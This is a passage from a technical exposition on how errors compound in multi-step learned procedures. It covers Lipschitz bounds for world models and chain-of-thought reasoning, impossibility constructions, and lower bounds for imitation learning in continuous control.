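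The bound is exact for some systems, however. If the true system multiplies its state by L at each step and the model does the same but then adds e, the gap after K steps is e · (1 + L + … + L^{K−1}).

Planning programs often give less weight to distant rewards, which makes late errors matter less. Let a reward n steps ahead count γⁿ times its size, with γ below 1, and let the reward function have Lipschitz constant 1. The same paper shows that the error in the predicted total reward is then at most

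γe / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL)).

The theorem covers L below 1/2, but the sum behind its bound converges whenever γL is below 1. Discounting therefore keeps the bound finite even for a slightly expanding model, with L between 1 and 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, the bound is about 36e for L = 0.5, 380e for L = 1, and 613e for L = 1.02.

A lower Lipschitz constant does not always make a better model. Asadi and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of a pole balanced on a cart, with different caps on the size of the weights. They then trained controllers on these predictions and tested them in the actual environment. An intermediate cap worked best in this task and in a second one with a pendulum. A low cap limits amplification, but it can also prevent the network from matching the true motion, which raises e.

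### Predicting the end directly

A program can avoid the recursion by predicting the state after K steps directly. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, trained a separate function for each number of steps, each starting from the real initial state. They point out that a one-step model's predictions, which become its next inputs, may include states that cannot occur in the real system. In three simulated control tasks, with predictions up to eight steps ahead, controllers trained with the multi-step model did as well as or better than those trained with the one-step model. The total running time was less than twice that of the one-step model.

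However, the K-step map may be much harder to learn. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) compares the error of direct prediction with the recursive bound e · (1 + L + … + L^{K−1}). For e = 0.01 and L = 1.1, that bound is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. A direct prediction whose error is guaranteed to be at most 1 therefore has a worse guarantee than the step-by-step method at 10 steps but a better one at 50. The actual error of the step-by-step method may be far below its bound. For a contraction, the recursive bound stays moderate, and only experiments can show whether direct prediction is better.

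Reasoning in steps involves the same trade-off. A model that has learned only single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition may be unable to compute 7 × 26 directly. It can still compute each of the four intermediate results, but an error in one may carry into the next.

### Splitting the risk

In the recursion above, each state depends only on the state before it. Zhang and colleagues use a more general rule, in which step k takes the prompt and all earlier questions and answers as inputs, 2k − 1 in total. In the multiplication example, the fourth step has seven inputs but uses only the second and third answers.

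They call a prompt x recoverable if the last question q_K on its correct trajectory has the same right answer as x, that is, if g(q_K) = g(x). Every product of a one-digit and a two-digit number is recoverable under the multiplication rule. For example, the last question for 7 × 26 is 140 + 42, and g gives 182 for both.

Let q̂_K be the last question on the procedure's own trajectory. The procedure answers f(q̂_K), and for a recoverable prompt the right answer is g(q_K). Comparing both with f(q_K) gives

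ℓ(f(q̂_K), g(q_K)) ≤ ℓ(f(q̂_K), f(q_K)) + ℓ(f(q_K), g(q_K)).

Averaged over prompts, the first term on the right is the trajectory-mismatch risk and the second is the correct-trajectory risk. f(q_K) is the comparison point here, as f(s) was in the recursion.

Breaking a problem into steps can help by reducing the correct-trajectory risk. This risk is small if f answers the last questions of correct trajectories well, and those questions may be much closer to the training questions than the prompts are. If they are not close, the limits of domain adaptation described earlier apply to f.

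If a prompt is not recoverable, the step rule leads to the wrong answer even when every sub-question is answered correctly. The bound on the risk then has a third term, the loss between g(q_K) and g(x), which good answers to the sub-questions cannot reduce. Zhang and colleagues give an example with f(x) = x and g(x) = |x|. For a prompt x between 0 and some positive limit, the first question is x + M, and each later question repeats the previous answer. Since f and g agree on positive numbers, the trajectories coincide and the other two terms are 0. But the final answer is x + M instead of x, so the absolute loss is M.

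### Two ways to carry an error forward

The main theorem bounds the trajectory-mismatch risk by means of three Lipschitz constants: λ for the loss, φ for the learned answer map f, and δ for each step of the step rule. With d(f, g) for the uniform error, it states that

trajectory-mismatch risk ≤ (λφδ/2) · α_K(φ, δ) · d(f, g).

The number α_K(φ, δ) is the amplification factor. Adding the correct-trajectory risk to the right-hand side gives a bound on the total risk.

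In the proof, let D_k be the distance between the k-th questions of the two trajectories. D_1 is 0, because the first question depends only on the prompt. At any step i, the two answers differ by at most φD_i + d(f, g), by the same comparison as before. To simplify, we choose the unit of distance so that d(f, g) = 1.

The next question depends on earlier questions and answers. The constants of these inputs add up to at most δ, so the gap in the next question is at most δ times the largest gap among the earlier questions and answers. If z is the gap between two earlier questions, it can therefore reach the next question in two ways:

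- through the question itself, z → δz;
- through the answer to it, z → δ(φz + 1).

We call these the question update and the answer update. An answer update applies f, so it multiplies the old gap by at most φ and adds a new error of 1. A question update does not apply f, so it neither shrinks the gap nor adds a new error.

A chain of K questions starts with a gap of 0 and has K − 1 updates. The bound has to cover the worst sequence of updates, since their order affects the gap. Starting from a gap of z, an answer update followed by a question update gives δ²φz + δ², while the reverse order gives δ²φz + δ. The first result minus the second is δ(δ − 1).

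If δ is above 1, moving an answer update ahead of a question update therefore never lowers the result. The worst sequence has all its answer updates first, so that the question updates can enlarge the errors already present. If δ is at most 1, question updates cannot enlarge anything, and the worst sequence consists of answer updates only. In both cases the final gap is δ · α_K(φ, δ), where

α_K(φ, δ) = max over m = 0, …, K − 2 of δ^{K−2−m} · (1 + φδ + … + (φδ)^m).

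Here m + 1 is the number of answer updates, and the remaining K − 2 − m updates are question updates.

The last two steps of the proof bound the gap between the last answers by φ times the gap between the last questions, and the loss by λ/2 times the gap between the last answers. The loss has a Lipschitz constant for each of its two inputs, and these add up to at most λ, so the smaller one is at most λ/2. Since the loss is 0 when its inputs are equal, we can start from two equal answers and change only the input with the smaller constant. For the absolute loss, λ is 2 and λ/2 is 1.

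### When a contracting answer map is not enough

If φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1, the maximum is at m = K − 2. The amplification factor is then the geometric sum 1 + φδ + … + (φδ)^{K−2}, which can grow in the same three ways as the simple recursion. The sum has K − 1 terms because the new error in the last answer is part of the correct-trajectory risk.

The remaining case, φ below 1 and δ above 1, behaves differently. The last row of the table shows an example.

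| φ | δ | φδ | Geometric sum, K = 10 | α_K, K = 10 | α_K, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 19 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 154.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.7 | 29.9 | about 1,724 |

In the last row, φδ is only 0.75, but this does not keep the errors bounded, because the worst sequence uses the answer map only while that helps the gap grow. An answer update gives a larger gap than a question update when φz + 1 > z, that is, when z is below 1/(1 − φ), which is 2 for φ = 0.5. Two answer updates take the gap from 0 to 1.5 and then to 2.625. From there, f would shrink the gap by more than the new error could add, so the sequence switches to question updates. Seven of these multiply the gap by 1.5 each time, giving 44.9. Dividing by δ, which is a separate factor in the theorem, gives 29.9.

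When the step rule is expanding, making the answer map f less sensitive does not change the rate at which error grows, even if f is contracting, because differences between questions can reach later questions without passing through f. With φ = 0.01, δ = 1.5 and K = 20, the amplification factor is still about 1,478. The extra factor φ for the last answer reduces the bound under the absolute loss to about 22 times the uniform error, but each further step raises it by half. Only φ = 0 removes the problem entirely, and then f gives the same answer to every question.

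The risk of exponential growth depends on how the step rule uses its inputs. If it forms new questions only from the prompt and earlier answers, no question updates can occur, and the same proof gives the geometric sum. With φ = 0.5 and δ = 1.5, the factor is then 3.7 for K = 10 and stays below 4 for any K. The multiplication rule meets this condition, but a rule that copies or rewrites earlier questions does not. Language models usually take all their earlier text as input, including the questions.

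### Why no smaller factor would do

Zhang and colleagues prove that the bound is exact by constructing a case that reaches it for every choice of K, λ, φ and δ. In this case, questions and answers are real numbers, and f(z) = φz. They choose K different numbers s₁, …, s_K as the correct questions. The correct map g equals f − 1 at the first K − 1 of these numbers and f everywhere else.

The step rule follows the worst order of updates. At an answer update, the next question is s_k plus δ times the difference between the last answer and the correct one. At a question update, the next question is s_k plus δ times the difference between the last question and s_{k−1}. With correct answers, both differences are 0 and the questions are s₁, …, s_K. With f's answers, each question differs from its target by exactly the gap calculated in the proof. Since f and g agree at s_K, the correct-trajectory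 risk is 0, and all the loss comes from the mismatch.

This construction shows that no better bound can follow from these constants and the uniform error alone. Trained models may still have errors far below the bound, since the construction needs a step rule designed to maximize the error.

A low average error does not keep the chain accurate here. The two maps differ at only K − 1 isolated numbers, which a test on random inputs would miss, but those are exactly the inputs that occur in the chain.

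### What the bound assumes

The theorem uses the uniform error, which a test on sampled inputs cannot establish. The proof compares f with g only at questions on correct trajectories, so the theorem still holds if d(f, g) is the largest error on those questions. Worked solutions contain such questions, but training on them usually lowers the average error and leaves the largest error unknown.

Using one constant δ for all steps can also make the bound very loose. In the multiplication example, let the distance between two questions be the difference between their values. Correct arithmetic then has constant 1, and the largest constant of any step is 10, excluding the prompt, which both trajectories share. The learned map is never wrong by more than 1. If we use the constant of g instead of f in the proof, the bound on the final error is 1 + 10 · α₄(1, 10) = 1,111.

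Treating each step separately gives a much tighter bound. The first answer is off by at most 1, so the second question is off by at most 10 and its answer by at most 11. The third answer is off by at most 1. The last question is therefore off by at most 12 and the final answer by at most 13, compared with an actual error of 10. Li and colleagues similarly keep the steps separate by using the input Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a step's output with respect to its input.

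All three stability conditions are necessary for a bound of this kind, as the no-free-lunch theorem of Zhang and colleagues shows. Their setting is also narrower than the way language models work:

- The number of steps K is fixed. The paper suggests letting the correct trajectory determine K for each prompt, but a wrong answer can also make a model stop too early or continue too long.
- The steps are deterministic. Zhang and colleagues expect that randomness would complicate the notation without changing the basic picture, and the Wasserstein bound supports this for the simple recursion.
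- The step rule is given in advance. A language model usually writes both the questions and the answers, so it can also make mistakes in forming the next question. If the learned rule could be off by up to r, every update would add a further r to the gap.

### A related bound for in-context learning

A model doing in-context learning works out a task from examples in its prompt. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) bound the error on a prompt not seen in training. They define the loss at a prompt as the distance between the model's answer and an ideal model's, and assume that this loss has a finite Lipschitz constant along the straight line from the new prompt to a training prompt.

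They connect this constant with how clearly the examples identify the task. The examples in "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?" fit both capitals and largest cities, so a small change to them may change the answer. The examples in "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul, USA → ?" fit largest cities but not capitals, so the answer should be less sensitive to such changes.

The proof approximates the loss along the line by a polynomial of degree n. A classical inequality then limits how much larger the polynomial can be on the whole line than on the part covered by training prompts. If the prompts cover a share c > 0 of the line, it can be at most (4/c)ⁿ times as large.

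But the paper defines prompts as strings of limited length from a finite vocabulary, so there are only finitely many of them. Even if each string is mapped to a point in a continuous space, a line can pass through only finitely many of these points, and their total length is 0. The share c is therefore 0, and the theorem does not apply. To repair this, we would have to count whole regions around the training prompts as covered and assume a low loss throughout them, including at points that correspond to no text.

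In this part of the paper, the model also always picks the most probable word. That choice jumps when a different word becomes the most probable, so it has no Lipschitz constant there. A loss that is constant between such jumps has a finite Lipschitz constant only if it is constant everywhere.

Even where the assumptions hold, the polynomial makes the bound worse. Let h be the Lipschitz constant of the loss along the line times the line's length, and let B be the largest loss on training prompts. The Lipschitz condition alone gives a loss of at most B + h at the new prompt. The detailed theorem of Tong and colleagues gives at most

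AⁿB + (1 + Aⁿ)/2, with A = 4/c and n equal to h² rounded up.

Their informal version omits the second term. For h = 2, B = 0.01 and half the line covered, the simple bound is 2.01 and the theorem's bound is about 2,089. Since A is at least 4, the simple bound is always smaller.

Tong and colleagues use a recursion like the one at the start of this section for reasoning in K steps, with separate constants for each step. After step k, the gap between the model's prompt and the ideal model's prompt is at most a_k times the old gap plus b_k times the new error. An early error is therefore multiplied by all the later constants a_k. If each is 1.5 and K is 20, the first error grows by a factor of about 1,478. The informal theorem shows only a sum over steps, without these products.

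The detailed theorem for K steps bounds the model's error on its own last prompt, but one term in that bound is the final error of the whole procedure, so the theorem doesn't limit the final error. Rearranging the same triangle inequality shows that the final error is at most the model's error on its own last prompt plus the ideal model's Lipschitz constant times the gap between the two last prompts. The recursion bounds that gap if the model's errors on the prompts it writes for itself are small.

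## What breaks when one stability condition is removed

The bound on the trajectory-mismatch risk uses three Lipschitz constants: one for the answer map, one for the loss and one for the step rule. The impossibility theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers procedures that lack one of the three. Choose any number of steps K of at least 2, any ceiling M > 0 on the loss, any tolerance ε > 0, however small, and one condition to drop. Then there are a space of questions and answers, a loss with values between 0 and M, two maps f and g, a step rule and a distribution of recoverable prompts for which

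- f and g are never more than ε apart;
- the two remaining conditions hold with constants of at most ε;
- the correct-trajectory risk is 0;
- the trajectory-mismatch risk and the total risk both equal M.

The loss cannot exceed M, so the procedure does as badly as possible. M can grow while K, ε and the constants stay the same, so no finite bound that depends only on the number of steps, the uniform error, the correct-trajectory risk and two of the three constants holds in every case.

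The proof consists of three constructions, one for each condition. With K = 3, M = 1 and ε = 0.1, they produce these trajectories, written as question → answer:

| Condition dropped | Own trajectory | Correct trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Answer map | 1 → 0.1, 0.005 → 0, 0.00025 → 20 | 1 → 0, 0 → 0, 0 → 0 |
| Loss | 1 → 0.1, 0.01 → 0.001, 0.0001 → 0.00001 | 1 → 0, 0 → 0, 0 → 0 |
| Step rule | 0 → 0.1, 201 → 20, 201 → 20 | 0 → 0, 1 → 0, 1 → 0 |

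### A spike in the answer map

Here inputs and answers are numbers from 0 to 20. The correct map g gives 20 at the single input 0.00025 and 0 everywhere else. The learned map f matches g except at input 1, where it gives 0.1 instead of 0. The loss is 5 percent of the distance between two answers, up to a maximum of 1.

Under the step rule, the first question is always 1, the second is 0.05 times the first answer, and the third is 0.05 times the second question. With correct answers, the questions are 1, 0 and 0, and the final answer is 0, which is the right answer to the prompt 0. But f returns 0.1 for the first question, so the second question is 0.005 and the third is 0.00025. Each of these two steps shrinks the error twentyfold, but the third question still lands on the spike, where f returns 20, so the loss is 0.05 · 20 = 1.

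The spike represents a narrow range of inputs on which a model's output is far from its outputs on nearby inputs. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) observe in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* that random tests are more likely to cover a program's behaviour if the program has no such isolated peaks.

The example depends on an exact coincidence. If f's answer at input 1 had been 0.099, the third question would have missed the spike and the final answer would have been right. Widening the spike removes this dependence. If both maps rise to 20 in a triangle around 0.00025 with a base of 0.0002, and f's error at 1 also becomes a small triangle, then any first answer above 0.06, up to the permitted 0.1, leads to a wrong final answer.

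With these changes f is continuous and has a Lipschitz constant of 200,000, so the bound for stable procedures applies. But the bound is about 500,000, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. So continuity is not enough for a useful guarantee, and a finite Lipschitz constant is enough only if it is reasonably small. With this loss, these steps and a uniform error of 0.1, the bound stays below 1 as long as the constant of f is below about 273.

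The correct map g has the same spike as f. This is necessary because g's constant can take the place of f's, as in the recursion of Asadi and colleagues. The two final answers then differ by at most the uniform error plus g's constant times the gap between the questions. If g had a constant of 0.1 in the example, the total risk would be at most about 0.005, however much f jumped within its tolerance.

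So a guarantee needs either f or g to be stable. This matters because computers round numbers all the time, and rounding can make f unstable. For example, if f computes g's answer and rounds it to one decimal place, f has no Lipschitz constant, but it is never more than 0.05 from g. If g has Lipschitz constant 1, the simple recursion limits the error after 100 steps to 5.

However, the argument using g again requires f to be accurate on the procedure's own trajectory, and it fails when a small change in the input can change the correct answer a lot, as is often the case with text.

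### A loss that accepts only the exact answer

The construction for the loss uses the 0-1 loss, and its questions and answers are numbers from 0 to 1. The correct answer is always 0, but f returns a tenth of the question. The step rule sets the first question to 1 and each later question to a tenth of the previous answer.

The procedure's answers are 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001, so the error shrinks a hundredfold from one answer to the next. After ten steps it would be 10⁻¹⁹, and the loss would still be 1. Under the absolute loss, the risk after three steps would be 0.00001.

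This loss represents exact-match grading. If we measure distance by the share of characters that differ, a 10,000-character program with one wrong bracket is 0.0001 away from the correct program, but an exact-match grader gives it no more credit than a blank page. This is often the right policy, because the wrong bracket may stop the program from running, but it means the grade doesn't reflect how close a wrong program is to the correct one.

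Under this loss, f is a poor answer map because it agrees with g only at input 0. The correct-trajectory risk is 0 only because the correct trajectory ends at that input. The theorem measures how close f is to g by distance, and a small distance is not evidence of a low error rate under exact-match grading.

The construction also needs answers that can be arbitrarily close together without being equal. If all answers are whole numbers, two different answers are at least 1 apart, and the 0-1 loss has Lipschitz constant 1 in each of its inputs. A map within 0.1 of g would then equal g everywhere, and there would be no error to carry forward. A separate group of guarantees for discrete tokens requires exact agreement and uses no Lipschitz conditions.

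When answers are real numbers, some tolerance in grading can restore the guarantee. In the example, f and every step have constants of at most 0.1, which limits the gap between the final answers to about 0.001. If the grader first rounds answers to two decimal places, the procedure's answer becomes 0.00 and passes. But if the correct answer were 0.005, where rounding switches from 0.00 to 0.01, an arbitrarily small error could still turn a pass into a fail. Rounding therefore restores the guarantee only when the correct answer is further from a rounding boundary than the largest possible error.

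### An if-statement in the step rule

In the last construction, questions and answers are numbers from 0 to 201, and both maps change by at most 0.1 per unit. From 0 to 1, g is 0, while f falls steadily from 0.1 to 0. Above 1, the two maps are identical and rise by 0.1 per unit, reaching 20 at 201. The loss is again 5 percent of the distance, capped at 1.

The first question is 0. If the answer is 0, the step rule sets the second question to 1; otherwise it sets it to 201. The third question repeats the second. The correct first answer is 0, so the correct trajectory goes to 1 and ends with the answer 0. Since f returns 0.1 instead, its trajectory goes to 201 and ends with the answer 20.

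f makes no mistake after its first answer, because 20 is the right answer to 201. The multiplication of 7 by 26 went wrong in a similar way, but there an error of 1 became an error of 10, and a smaller error would have grown into a proportionally smaller one. Here an error of 0.1 and an error of a billionth lead to the same wrong question. Ordinary calculations can also contain such a branch. For example, whether a quadratic equation has a real solution depends on the sign of its discriminant, so an error that changes the discriminant from 0 to −0.1 changes the answer from one real solution to none.

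One unstable step is enough to cause this failure. If we also made the second question 0 and put the branch in the third step, the other steps would have constant 0 and the final answer would still be 20. A guarantee therefore has to cover every step of the rule, including steps that rarely matter.

Chaudhuri and colleagues show, however, that many programs with if-statements are stable, although they describe conditional branching as perhaps the most basic reason why software can be discontinuous. The absolute value of x is x on one branch and −x on the other, and these agree at 0, where the program switches branches. Sorting algorithms also have many branches, but if each number in a list changes by at most 0.1, each entry of the sorted list also changes by at most 0.1.

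Their method for checking a branch first verifies that the code on each side is continuous, then that both sides give the same result wherever a tiny change could flip the test. The step rule above fails the second check because, at an answer of 0, one side gives 1 and the other gives 201. If we change the second side to 1 plus a tenth of the answer, both sides give 1 at an answer of 0, and the rule has constant 0.1 at that step. The same slip then leads to the question 1.01 and the final answer 0.001, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.00005.

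Stability also depends on which result a step passes on. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of finding the shortest path through a network. If every link's length changes by at most some amount, the length of the shortest path changes by at most that amount times the number of links, but the path itself can change completely. If two routes are 10 and 10.1 kilometres long, an error of 0.2 kilometres may make the step choose the wrong one, though the length it computes is still nearly right. This is safe if a later step uses only the length, but not if it looks up hotels along the route.

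Another of their examples is the knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a budget. The best total value changes in proportion to changes in the items' values. But it can jump when an item's cost or the budget changes even slightly, because the best set may become unaffordable. A designer can sometimes avoid instability by passing a stable quantity to the next step, but a problem with a hard limit may have no such quantity.

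### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem proves that accuracy at each step does not imply accuracy at the end. A test that scores each step with a correct history can therefore miss the failure almost entirely. In the spike example, such a test would measure losses of 0.005, 0 and 0 at the three steps, while the actual procedure has a loss of 1.

The result does not require putting all the probability on a single test prompt, as the proof does. In all three constructions, the first question does not depend on the prompt, so every prompt leads to the same final answer, and any recoverable prompt incurs the full loss. In the spike example, every number from 0 to 20 except 0.00025 is recoverable, so the risk is also 1 if prompts are drawn uniformly from that interval.

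But the same feature makes these problems very easy to learn. Every worked solution contains the same first question, and in each construction f gives the wrong answer to it. A learner that fitted one worked solution exactly would correct this mistake, and the rest of its trajectory would then be right. The theorem is therefore an impossibility result only in the weak sense, and does not show that learners must fail on such problems.

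Very small constants also require a large space. If the loss has a total constant of 0.1, two answers must be at least 20 apart before the loss can reach 1. If f also has constant 0.1, two questions must be at least 200 apart to produce such answers, which is why the if-statement jumps from 1 to 201. For ε = 0.001, these distances become 2,000 and 2 million. On a bounded space, a sufficiently flat loss limits the risk for any procedure. With constants around 1, though, similar examples fit between 0 and 2, so the need for a large space only weakens the claim that the remaining constants can be as small as we like.

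The theorem still holds as a worst-case claim, which needs only one counterexample, however untypical. How often trained models come near such cases is an empirical question. But spikes, exact-match grading and if-statements are all common in real systems, so the missing conditions can matter in practice.

Every learner does fail on a modified version of the if-statement example. Each of N prompts has its own first question, and neighbouring questions are 1/N apart. For each first question, a fair coin flip decides whether the correct answer is 0 or 0.1/N. If it is 0, the second and last question is A, whose correct answer is 0. If it is 0.1/N, the last question is B, whose correct answer is 20.

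A learner can answer 0 to every first question and memorise the answers to A and B. Its answers are never off by more than 0.1/N on any question in a correct trajectory, and its correct-trajectory risk is 0. But a learner has no information about the coin for a prompt it has not seen. The right final answer is equally likely to be 0 or 20, so any learner's expected loss on that prompt is at least 1/2. With a million prompts and 10,000 worked solutions, the average risk over all outcomes of the coins is at least 0.495, so at least one outcome gives a risk of at least 0.495.

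This combines the branch with the no-free-lunch argument for a single step. Without the branch, not knowing the coins would hardly matter, because the two possible answers to a first question are almost equal. The branch turns that negligible uncertainty into a choice between 0 and 20. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) also proves lower bounds for whole classes of learners, in its case for imitating an expert in continuous control.

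### Stability only where the procedure goes

Requiring a small Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs may be excessive, since a procedure visits only a few of them. The proof of the bound for stable procedures compares f only between each question on the procedure's own trajectory and the corresponding correct question. *ATLAS* (2026), a paper on planning with a learned model, states the simple recursion in this form. It assumes a Lipschitz condition only on the true and predicted states that the proof compares, and a small one-step error only at the true states.

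The spike example violates even this weaker condition. At the third step, the inputs to f are 0.00025 and 0 and the outputs are 20 and 0, so f stretches the distance by a factor of 80,000. The weaker condition is enough for a guarantee, but it is difficult to use because the procedure's own inputs to f are unknown until it has run. By then, anyone who also has the correct trajectory can compute the final error directly and no longer needs a bound.

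A condition on a neighbourhood of the correct trajectory avoids this difficulty. Suppose the constants φ and δ hold as long as every question stays within distance r of the correct one. Both trajectories start with the same question. If all questions so far have stayed within r, the constants apply to the next step, and the next question is at most δ · α_K(φ, δ) · d(f, g) from the correct one, where α_K is the amplification factor. If this number is below r, the trajectory never leaves the neighbourhood, and the usual bound holds.

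The argument gives an error threshold for the spike. Both maps are flat between 0 and the spike at 0.00025, so φ is 0 there, while δ is 0.05 and the amplification factor is 1. The trajectory is safe if 0.05 times the uniform error is below 0.00025, so the error must be below 0.005. The actual error of 0.1 is twenty times this threshold. Local stability can therefore replace global stability, but the error must meet a stricter limit.

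For the if-statement, no positive limit on the first answer's error is strict enough, because the correct first answer is 0, exactly where the rule switches. If the rule switched at 0.5 instead, any error under 0.5 would leave the procedure on the right branch. Exact-match grading is worse because the loss jumps at the right answer, wherever that is. However small the error, the loss is 0 only when the final answers are exactly equal.

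*TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for a controller that imitates an expert. It assumes that a small disturbance to the expert's actions causes only a small deviation from the expert's path. If the learned controller's actions are close enough to the expert's at every state within ε of that path, the controller also stays within ε of it. The paper adds that it is not obvious how to ensure this closeness with recordings of the expert alone. Such recordings follow the expert's path and need not cover the other states within ε of it.

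*Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) compares a single prediction of a physical system over a time T with two successive predictions over T/2. In regions where the true motion over T/2 has Lipschitz constant L and every prediction is accurate to within ε, the two results differ by at most (2 + L) · ε, which is 0.05 for L = 3 and ε = 0.01. The bound is not finite at a shock wave or a collision, where L is unbounded. It also fails if the model's halfway prediction lands outside the region where L holds, even when the true halfway state lies inside it.

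Measuring sensitivity on correct solutions is easier, but it can miss the problem altogether. Li and colleagues bound the extra loss from running a procedure on its own steps by two terms. The first is the errors on correct steps multiplied by products of the spectral norms of the input Jacobians, also evaluated on correct steps. The second is a remainder that grows with the squares of the procedure's earlier errors and with the Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian, which measures how quickly the sensitivity can change.

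If we smooth the spike so that f has a derivative everywhere, the derivative at the correct last question is still 0. The first term is therefore 0, as if the early mistake had no effect on the final answer, and the whole error of 20 falls into the remainder. A curve that is flat at 0 and reaches 20 at 0.00025 must have a slope that changes at a rate of at least 640 million per unit somewhere in between. Nobody could detect this rapid change from derivatives at the correct questions alone.

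## Imitating an expert in continuous control

Most of the failures described so far are single bad cases, which a well-designed learner might avoid. The result for imitation in continuous control is stronger, because every learner in a broad class fails on some problem, even though the problems look easy.

An expert controls a system, such as a robot arm, by choosing an action u in each state x. States and actions are lists of real numbers. After each action, the system moves to the next state, S(x, u). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The expert's policy g corresponds to the correct answer map, the learned policy f to the learned answer map, and S to the step rule.

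The learner receives n recordings of the expert, each K steps long. It is not given S, and it cannot test a policy on the system or query the expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits f to the recorded state-action pairs by ordinary supervised learning.

The training error is the average distance between f's action and the expert's at states on the expert's path, summed over the K steps. It uses distance because a learner is unlikely to match a real-valued action exactly. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, which changes by no more than the state and action do. The execution error is the extra cost when f controls the system instead of the expert.

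### Incremental stability

The stability condition compares two runs of the same system. The first starts in x₁ and receives the actions u₁, u₂, …, and the second starts in x₁′ and receives u₁′, u₂′, …. The system has exponential incremental input-to-state stability if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for all such runs,

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρᵗ · ‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + Σ_{k=1}^{t} Cρ^{t−k} · ‖u_k − u_k′‖.

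The effect of any difference in the starting state or in an action therefore fades exponentially. If two runs start in the same state and their actions never differ by more than e, their states stay within Ce/(1 − ρ) of each other. For the system x → 0.9x + u, this bound is 10e for a run of any length.

A stable system need not be a contraction, because C can exceed 1. For example, the system that maps (a, b) to (0.5a + 10b, 0.5b) is stable, but a difference of 1 in b becomes a difference of 10 in a after one step. The difference in a is still 10 after two steps, then falls to 7.5, 5 and about 3.1 over the next three.

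A policy and a system are stable together if the same inequality holds when the policy chooses the actions and u stands for disturbances added to those actions. This condition is separate from the stability of the system alone, because a policy that reacts to the state in the wrong way can make a stable system unstable.

### When the learned policy and the system are stable together

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie begin with a positive result in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. If the learned policy and the true system are stable together, and f has Lipschitz constant L, then

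execution error ≤ C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) · training error.

To see why, we can compare two runs that start under the expert g, one in which f takes over at step t and one in which it takes over at step t + 1. The runs are identical until step t, when f and g choose actions a distance d apart at the same state on the expert's path. This difference changes the cost of that step by at most d.

From then on f controls both runs. By stability, their states then differ by at most Cd, Cρd, Cρ²d and so on, for a total of at most Cd/(1 − ρ). The actions differ by at most L times as much as the states, so the later costs change by at most (1 + L) · Cd/(1 − ρ). Adding the d from step t, which is at most Cd/(1 − ρ), gives the factor in the bound. Moving the takeover one step at a time from the end of the run to the beginning adds up the distances d over all steps. The average of this sum over runs is the training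 error.

For C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the factor is 60 for any K. As in the simple recursion, f needs to be accurate only at states on the expert's path.

The premise is hard to satisfy when the learner doesn't know S. A learner that knew S could consider only policies that are stable together with it, but otherwise it may choose a policy that suits a different system.

### Exponential error in stable systems

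The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues concerns learners that return simple policies. A simple policy is a smooth function of the current state, plus noise whose distribution does not depend on the state. Smooth here means that the function's Lipschitz constant is at most L and its slope changes at a rate of at most M. Many ordinary neural networks are simple policies, with or without added Gaussian noise of fixed size.

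They construct a family of problems in which the expert and the system are smooth and deterministic. In each problem the system is stable alone and also stable together with its expert, and the constants don't depend on K or n. The problems contain an unknown function of k variables with smoothness s, where s is at least 2. Some learner achieves a training error of order ε_n = n^(−s/k) on every problem in the family. But for every learner that returns simple policies, there is a problem in the family on which the execution error is at least a constant times

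min(1.05^K · ε_n, 1/(ML²)).

Up to constants, the execution error is therefore 131 times the achievable training error for K = 100 and about 17,000 times for K = 200, unless it reaches the cap first.

More data helps very little. With k = s = 2, ε_n is 1/n. If we ignore the constants and set L = M = 1, the lower bound reaches its cap after about 283 steps with a million recordings. With ten million, it takes only about 47 steps more.

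The result depends on the kind of policy the learner returns, not on how the learner found it. It covers behaviour cloning as well as methods that infer the expert's goals or learn from recorded rewards, provided they don't interact with the system. All problems in the family share one cost function, so knowing it does not help the learner. A companion theorem shows that the large errors occur with at least a constant probability, so rare failures do not explain the result.

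### Two systems that the recordings cannot tell apart

At the centre of the proof are two systems with two-dimensional states (a, b). For one choice of the parameter in the paper, they are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next state without any action | (1.4a + 0.6b, −0.6a + 0.2b) | (−0.9a + 0.6b, 0.2b) |
| Expert's action, which is added to this | (−1.4a − 0.6b, 0.6a) | (0.9a − 0.6b, 0) |
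| Next state under the expert | (0, 0.2b) | (0, 0.2b) |

Both systems are stable without any action. In system 1, a would grow by a factor of 1.4 per step on its own, but it pushes b in the opposite direction, and b then pulls a back.

Suppose every recording starts with a = 0. The expert keeps a at 0, and the two systems produce identical recordings. In both, the expert takes the action (−0.6b, 0) in state (0, b), and the next state is (0, 0.2b). The recordings contain no information about how the expert would react to a nonzero a, and the correct reaction has opposite signs in the two systems, −1.4a in system 1 and +0.9a in system 2.

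A learner that copies the expert at a = 0 must include the term −0.6b in its action, which cancels the influence of b on a that had kept system 1 stable. The learner's own reaction to a, say pa, must now provide the stability. Each step multiplies a by 1.4 + p in system 1 and by −0.9 + p in system 2. The first factor lies between −1 and 1 only if p is between −2.4 and −0.4, and the second only if p is between −0.1 and 1.9. No p satisfies both. The best compromise, p = −0.25, multiplies the size of a by 1.15 per step in both systems, or by about 1,080 over 50 steps. Using the expert's reaction from the wrong system is worse, multiplying it by 2.3 per step.

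In the full construction, half of the runs start in a separate region, where the right first action is an unknown nonlinear function of the state. The expert's first action brings the system exactly to (0, 0), but a learner can only estimate the function, so its first action leaves a small nonzero a of order ε_n. If everything were linear, a few noiseless recordings would be enough to determine the expert's first action exactly, and there would be no error to amplify.

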